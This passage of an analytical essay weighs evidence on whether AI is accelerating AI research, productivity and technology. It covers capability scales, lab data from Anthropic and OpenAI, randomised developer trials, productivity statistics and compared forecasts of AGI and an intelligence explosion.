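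ARC-AGI also provides no long series of scores in which to look for a change in trend. When systems master one version, ARC Prize introduces a harder one and scores start again near the bottom. Someone who plots each version separately will see several steep rises but can't tell whether later rises represent more progress than earlier ones.

### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, and found that this formula fits fairly well:

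horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It lets us express the same progress in several ways. The last column below instead uses the formula for test scores, for a test with a slope of 1, and gives the ratio of right to wrong answers compared with GPT-4's ratio.

| System | Release | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | Right-to-wrong ratio (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1.0 |
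| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 1.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 2.9 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability score rose by 1.05 units, the horizon grew 48-fold and the right-to-wrong ratio grew almost threefold. The last step, from o3 to GPT-5, is the smallest in the table by capability score (0.14 units) and the largest in minutes (73). Progress across these six systems could therefore appear to be levelling off on a plot of the scores and exploding on a plot of the minutes.

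The ratio of right to wrong answers can't be used to decide which of them is correct, because it depends on the test. The ratio has a true zero, like the odds in chess, but on a test with a slope of 4 the same improvement would multiply it by 67.

Lewis gives a more extreme example. The measured horizon rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of about 400 minutes. If every additional minute represented the same gain in capability, that step would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

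A sudden change of pace is more informative than a gradual one. If a score suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, any quantity calculated smoothly from it does too, at the same moment. The 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024 on the Epoch index should therefore appear on other smooth scales. Ho and colleagues note that METR had found a similar break, from a doubling every seven months to one every four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

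This is some evidence that progress sped up in 2024, whatever the right scale is. It isn't conclusive, because a few scattered points can make a gradual bend look like a break. The scale may also be uneven at that point, since some leading systems of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that Nguyen and Fithian found to be nearly flat. Lewis adds that both measures may be distorted in the same way, because people wrote the tests behind them with the same generation of systems in mind.

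Hyperbolic growth would be harder to establish because it is a gradual bend, and Hutter's chess example showed that a change of scale can produce or remove such a bend. Epoch's recent data appear to show a single break followed by a steady pace, which isn't hyperbolic on the scale where the pace is steady. METR's chart can't reliably track the trend past 16 hours.

The feedback in Good's argument can be tested without a perfect scale of intelligence. When Cunningham and colleagues estimated its strength, they used points on the Epoch index only to link software efficiency to research effort. The points cancel out, so multiplying every value on the index by ten would not change the result. They still assumed that a point means about as much in one part of the index as in another. But research effort decides the result, and people can at least try to measure it in hours of skilled work.

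Time horizons need a similar conversion before they can show how much AI speeds up research. According to METR's January note, someone would have to record how long people spend instructing an AI system, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

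## Evidence from AI laboratories, trials and firms

If smarter AI speeds up technology, AI companies should be the first to notice. They use their newest systems before anyone else, and they do most of their work on computers, where AI can help with nearly all of it. Faster progress should then appear in other companies' software, in science and eventually in economic output.

### Who does the work inside AI companies

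The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither number measures how much faster the engineers work. Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed. Suppose an engineer spends a tenth of her time on routine code that makes up 80 percent of her lines. If Claude takes over all the routine code, it writes 80 percent of what she merges, but she gets only 11 percent more done. The eightfold rise counts lines regardless of their value, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain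 in productivity.

Anthropic also measured how well Claude does several kinds of research work:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training code of a small AI model run faster | About 3 times as fast (May 2025) | About 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
| Completing the most open-ended coding tasks without correction | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

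The first test has the most reliable measure, because a computer can time the code and check that it still works. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. But the 52-fold speed-up depends on how slow the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for their largest models, so that code may not have room for a similar gain.

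The other two tests use a Claude model as the judge. The last test also includes only moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So a researcher who always took Claude's advice would avoid some detours but give up many good ideas.

In a separate experiment, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while the agents closed 97 percent. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the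 result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates whole tasks instead of lines of code. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

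Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The cut-off between levels may also exaggerate the change. If a quarter of the work was just below the "leads" level in February, a small improvement could have moved all of it into that level. And a task can reach that level without taking any less time or producing a better result.

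OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead compares agents' running time with human working time. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that this measures the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The measure also counts all the time agents spend working, whether or not they discover anything.

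OpenAI announced at the same time that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though computing power grew significantly over the same period and may account for some of the increase.

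Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His reading seems to conflict with the rising success rates, but the two sets of results may cover different tasks.

In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the results match both companies' reports that agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what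 is worth doing.

### How much faster the research goes

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

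Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain from the volume of code instead. He assumed that each line was as good as before and that standard economic models apply, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

In a simple version of the calculation, the gain in research output depends on the weight given to coding. Suppose research output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of one half. If coding increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding has an exponent of only a quarter, output is multiplied by about 1.7.

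If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects she finishes. If each project needs a fixed amount of code, her output of code could also only double. An eightfold rise in code therefore doesn't fit this strict bottleneck model. Either researchers can partly replace other work with code, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

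One reply to Kwa's post describes how the second possibility could come about. With more code and easier testing, a team can try many more product ideas than before, yet find good ones about as often as it used to.

Anthropic has been more cautious in its formal assessments than its staff have been. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. In the September system card for Claude Opus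 5.5, Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

The staff's fourfold figure and the company's lower one can both be roughly right, because each person may produce four times as much while computing power limits the research as a whole. In the earlier formula for combining labour and computing power, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, quadrupling labour alone makes progress only 1.8 times as fast.

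In November, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff for the first independent check. METR concluded that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's own assessments, which compared the pace with what it would have been without AI rather than with the previous year's. If AI made research 1.4 times as fast, and additional chips and staff sped it up by the same factor, the pace would nearly double, but AI would account for only part of the increase.

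Outsiders can't check how much of the doubling AI caused. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up too.

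So AI has probably sped up AI research, but by much less than the growth in code or agent use suggests. A speedup of less than twofold would also leave the software feedback loop below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

### From faster coding to useful software

A randomised trial avoids much of this uncertainty because chance decides when people may use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

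That trial tested much weaker systems than today's, and developers who know a project well may gain the least from help. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data in which developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, but the 95 percent range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

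The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the trial likely missed the tasks on which AI helps most. Trials of this kind get harder to run as the tools improve, which is a problem because developers' own estimates were so wrong in the first trial.

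A trial that times individual tasks also can't show what happens to the project afterwards. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compares open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated quality checks rose by about 30 percent and code complexity by about 41 percent, and these increases lasted. Messier code may have slowed the later work. But the projects weren't assigned at random, and some developers may have adopted Cursor because they were about to start a burst of work.

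Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At 180 percent, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match the extra coding, as they might have if it had made each release larger or better.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because users have limited time and may stay with a familiar program even when a better one appears. A company's internal software may also be valuable even if no one outside the company downloads it. Even so, the result is a reason not to equate more code with more progress. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers keep their code, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. It would be surprising if the amount of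 useful new software grew nearly as much.

### Mathematics and the wet laboratory

Mathematicians need no factories, customers or laboratory equipment, so AI can do more of their work than of most scientists' work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for an important special class of shapes, but the manuscript did not go through OpenAI's standard procedure.

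Lean can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows from the definitions, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Someone must also decide whether the result is new or interesting. If one expert spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts, reviewing them all would take about 14 years. The number of manuscripts therefore measures how fast the model can write mathematics, and it will take longer to learn how much mathematics has advanced.

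AI had less effect in the only randomised trial so far of its use in hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Both groups tried a series of tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

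About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent). These numbers are far too small to reveal even a fairly large effect. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

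These novices used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't conclude that current systems would help as little. We also can't learn much from novices about how AI would affect the work of trained biologists. But the trial does measure performance in physical lab work, which the mathematical results didn't require. Someone who gets a correct explanation from an AI model still has to handle the cells properly and wait for them to grow, and a mistake can set the work back by days.

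### Output in the wider economy

Productivity statistics cover the whole economy but are weak evidence about causes. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) report in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that American output per hour grew by about 2.2 percent a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, up from about 1.4 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. By mid-2025, output per hour was roughly 1.9 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend.

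In a survey to estimate AI's contribution to productivity, workers reported how much time generative AI saved them. Their answers implied that it saved about 1.6 percent of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use it. A standard model of production converts this into a productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT. AI could therefore account for most of the rise in productivity above its earlier trend, if the workers' estimates are right and they use the saved time to produce more.

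Both conditions are doubtful. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and an office worker who finishes early may take a longer break. Productivity could also have risen for other reasons, such as changes in work after the pandemic. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that industries with larger time savings tended to have faster productivity growth, but those industries may have been growing faster anyway.

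Managers report much less. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Executives might easily miss a gain of one percent, so their answers are compatible with a small benefit but not with a widespread transformation.

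Total output is even harder to interpret than output per hour. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts towards economic output straight away, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Faster growth during a construction boom would therefore be poor evidence that AI was speeding up the rest of the economy. Both surveys also predate the agents that AI companies were using by the summer of 2026, so they can't show what those agents will do once other firms adopt them.

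### A lasting bottleneck or a delay

The gap between what AI systems can do and what people produce with them has two plausible explanations. People may need more time to reorganise their work around AI. Or the work may contain steps that AI can't speed up, in which case reorganising won't close the gap.

Electricity is the usual example of a delay, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, owners often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger benefits came after they gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work. Electric motors supplied more than half of the power by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly over the next decade.

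Many firms may now be at the same stage as factories that had installed a single large electric motor but had not yet reorganised production. They give employees a chatbot but keep the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions. If so, reorganising work could raise output considerably even without better AI.

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for AI companies, which have the newest models, employees who know how to use them and a strong incentive to reorganise. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, but the company judged that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Slow adoption can hardly explain most of that difference.

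Computing power probably explains some of it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, the share of its training chips that researchers gave to that class of model fell by 59 percent. They moved about 85 percent of the freed chips to other models. Researchers had probably been short of chips, since they found other uses for them so quickly, and more AI labour doesn't create more chips.

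Other bottlenecks have been easier to relieve. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human reviewers couldn't keep up, so the company introduced an automated reviewer. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. At OpenAI, agents have become so good at fixing problems with research equipment and software that one support team stopped holding its regular help sessions.

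Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from many small improvements, which Claude can increasingly make, and that good judgement may be just another skill that models learn. This is possible, and the rise from 51 to 64 percent in choosing the next step is some evidence for it. But the results at moments when people had chosen well are much less encouraging, as are the two rejected papers. If judgement improves slowly, people will have to select from a growing amount of competent work.

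If delay explains the gap between coding and releases at the software firms that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied, releases and downloads should catch up as firms reorganise, even if they keep the same AI tools. If a lasting bottleneck explains it, better tools should lead to even more code but few additional releases. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and frequent new models make it harder to do so because firms rarely have time to adapt to one before the next arrives.

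A delay is the better explanation for AI's small effects on the economy as a whole so far, since many firms have barely changed how they work. That doesn't mean output will eventually rise as much as AI's abilities have. Anthropic itself gives the example of a drug whose effects take decades of use to appear, so even a far more intelligent system couldn't observe them sooner.

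## How the choice of quantity changes forecasts

Forecasters who give the same year can be predicting very different things. Roodman's projection has a median date of 2047 for world output reaching infinity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that 2047 was also the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) among its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. These dates agree only by coincidence. Machines could outperform people at every task without output growing nearly as fast as Roodman projects.

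### What different people call an explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their definition is about AI progress, and faster technology is a possible consequence. They think AI could radically accelerate technology, but that even generally superhuman AI might not, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations take time. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

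They also admit that they have no precise test for an intelligence explosion. Their definition would cover both three years of progress in six months, a sixfold acceleration, and two years in one month, a 24-fold acceleration. They suggest tracking how much of the research AI produces and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Until someone sets thresholds for these measures, people with all the data could still disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

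In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts used the same term for a claim about technology. It asked some of them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Someone who expects AI progress to explode while medicine and construction stay slow should accept Chan and colleagues' claim and reject this one.

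The 2022 edition asked about the two quantities separately. The median respondent gave an 80 percent chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for instance ten times as fast, within thirty years of machines outperforming people at every task. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions by then was 60 percent. Like Hanson, many researchers apparently thought technology could speed up a lot without vastly superhuman minds.

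AI company leaders have recently used "singularity" in a much weaker sense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. By that definition, even a modest speedup of AI research by AI would count, and the singularity may already have happened.

### The older dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also expected people to have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. That looks too early, since AI companies still depended on human researchers in 2023.

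Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he set the Singularity for 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

The 2045 date rests on Kurzweil's projections of computing power. By 2023, $1,000 bought about 1/400 of the computing he had projected, at ordinary precision. That gap is more than eight doublings, so this part of the forecast would be more than eight years late even if computing returned to the yearly doubling he expected. Yet his date for human-level conversation looks much better than it did in 2005, so he could turn out to be nearly right about what machines can do and still be wrong about the quantity he used to predict it.

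### How soon AI might do the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will reach particular abilities. One milestone is the "automated coder", which a company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

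The original model relied on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method very weak because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, then twice as fast, then three times as fast, their gain over working without AI doubles each time, from 0.5 to 1 to 2. The new method moved their forecast dates slightly earlier.

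The group made a bigger change in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The system could presumably replace the programmers too, so this forecast implies an automated coder by about 2027. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

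Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80 percent of the roughly twofold acceleration to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a figure that high by November. But the assessment is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any total acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so AI's contribution would range from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold if its 80 percent share is a share of the doublings.

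The date also depends on what they extrapolate:

- Research taste, roughly the ability to choose good research directions, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research that AI can carry out gives late 2027.
- Staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them give mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure.

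Even within AI research, the choice of quantity changes the forecast date by more than a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent. He also complains that people who discuss AI timelines often mean different milestones.

### From abilities to jobs and output

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI later, partly because their threshold is higher: AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The outcome also depends on a vote, since the panel forecasts whether most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

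These experts have also underestimated AI progress in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of those problems.

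In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The general system must also be able to assemble a model car, so its date depends partly on progress in robotics.

Small changes in wording can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The first group gave an even chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view, or imagined obstacles to automating a job that they overlooked when thinking about tasks. A year earlier, AI Impacts had put the occupation date at 2164.

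Economists usually forecast productivity or output instead. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that firms could profitably automate, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Those inputs now look low, but larger ones don't produce an explosion either. If AI halved the cost of half of all work, the same calculation would give 25 percent over ten years, or a little over 2 percent a year. The method leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which matters most to people who expect an explosion.

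Someone who wants to forecast technology from AI therefore has to connect the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) tries to do this and concludes that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. The table compares this forecast with the others. A single missed date can't refute a forecast stated as a probability, so for most of these forecasts the last column gives the result that would count most against them.

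| Forecaster | Quantity | Threshold | Date or probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Intelligence | Greater-than-human intelligence exists | 2005 to 2030 | None exists by the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Machine intelligence, projected from computing power | A billion times all human intelligence of 2005, created in one year | 2045 | A far smaller amount in 2045 |
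| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Ability at coding | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI | Median mid-2028 | Companies still need their engineers more than AI years later |
| Lifland and colleagues | Ability at AI research | AI alone is preferable to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | AI companies still need human researchers in 2028, with no deliberate slowdown |
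| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Ability at non-physical work | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | Agreement within a few years, or none by 2100 |
| Metaculus | Performance on set tests | One system passes them all | 2028 (weakly general), 2032 (general) | No system passes until much later |
| Grace and colleagues | Tasks or occupations | Machines can do all of them | 50% by 2047 (tasks), by 2116 (occupations) | Success or continued failure far from these dates |
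| Chan and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | Years of advances in months or less | Possible soon; no date | AI does all AI research, but progress doesn't accelerate |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technological progress | A century's worth in a decade | More likely than not, after AI matches human research effort | Much less than a century's progress in the following decade |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Productivity | Total gain from AI over ten years | At most 0.66% | A clearly larger gain from AI |
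| Nordhaus (2021) | Economic output | Growth above 20% a year | A century or more away | Growth above 20% within a few decades |

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with computing power and software efficiency. In early 2025, they estimated that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year. They call the total contribution of these workers "AI research effort" and measure it by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work remotely.

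Their baseline assumes that developers use every improvement to run more AI systems rather than smarter ones. They expect smarter systems to add more, but do not estimate how much. So the first half of their case for an "intelligence explosion" is largely about a growing workforce, like the labour explosion Ord describes.

They compare this with human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year, and say that AI's contribution grows at least 600 times faster. That figure compares annual percentage growth, since a 25-fold rise is a gain of 2,400 percent, or 600 times 4 percent. Comparing doubling times is also correct and gives a smaller but still very large ratio of about 80, because AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years.

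They count research effort until the part of their argument called "The technology explosion", where they turn to technological progress. Their main reason for connecting the two is that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technology, and AI would in effect increase that supply.

The model accounts for inventions getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. It implies that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 percent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century. If that growth is just enough to keep technology advancing at today's pace, then making the last of that century's progress ten times as fast takes about 50 × 10, or 500, times today's effort.

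In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten millionfold over a decade. They say this would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress if research needed only thinking. But research also needs physical work, equipment and experiments, some of which have to happen one after another. They give three reasons why these requirements are unlikely to prevent a century of progress in a decade.

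They argue that slow fields don't limit the average, because even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation might advance fast enough to make up for it. Whether this argument works depends on how we add up progress across fields. Suppose half of technology advances 20 times as fast as today and the other half doesn't speed up. The average speed is then 10.5 times today's, which could be called a technology explosion. But a project that needs equal amounts of work from both halves, one after the other, would finish only 1.9 times as fast. Most things people want from technology, such as a new treatment or a cheaper house, need some work from the slow half.

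They also expect abundant thinking to make experiments much more productive. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, while companies invested in more equipment and eventually in robots. I think this is their best reply, because it explains how better thinking could shorten the slow part of the work itself. How much it could do so depends on the field.

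Their remaining reason is that AIs doing research would have advantages over people. They could master many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. These advantages would improve the thinking, but they would help with a bottleneck only if better thinking can remove it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for physical limits by requiring ten times as much additional research effort, or about 10,000-fold in total. Their conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. But they assume that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If 15 percent of the work can't speed up, a century's worth of progress takes at least 15 years, whether research effort grows 10,000-fold or ten millionfold. The large margin protects their conclusion against errors about the amount of research effort, but not against this kind of bottleneck.

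The abstract of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a century of progress in "just a few years", a stronger claim than most of the paper makes. If that means three years, technology has to advance 33 times as fast, and no more than 3 percent of the work can stay at its old speed.

### Agreeing about AI and disagreeing about technology

A tenfold acceleration of all technology requires that at least 90 percent of the work can speed up, however good the thinking is, because the remaining 10 percent already takes a tenth of the original time. At exactly 90 percent, the rest would have to take no time at all:

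| Share of the work that can speed up | How much faster it must go for a tenfold gain overall |
|---|---|
| 90% | Infinitely fast |
| 92% | 46 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 11 times |

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect AI to take over all research in 2030 and to do the thinking 100 times as fast as people. Anna thinks 5 percent of the work of developing technology can't speed up, and Ben thinks 40 percent can't. Anna should expect technology to advance about 17 times as fast and to make a century of progress by 2036. Ben should expect it to advance about 2.5 times as fast and reach the same point around 2071.

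Anna and Ben agree about everything that the AI Futures Project forecasts, but their dates for technology are 35 years apart. Better AI would not settle the disagreement, because even if it did the thinking a million times as fast, Anna's date would be 2035 and Ben's 2070. They should study the slow share of the work, which Anna puts at 5 percent and Ben at 40 percent, for example by measuring how much of the time in drug development or chip manufacturing is spent on steps that better planning couldn't shorten. Ben should move towards Anna's date if AI starts to eliminate experiments he thought were necessary.

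In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for predictions about society under several hypothetical conditions, to find out where they disagreed about the effects of faster AI research. Questions like these can reveal disagreements that a single forecast date for AGI would hide.

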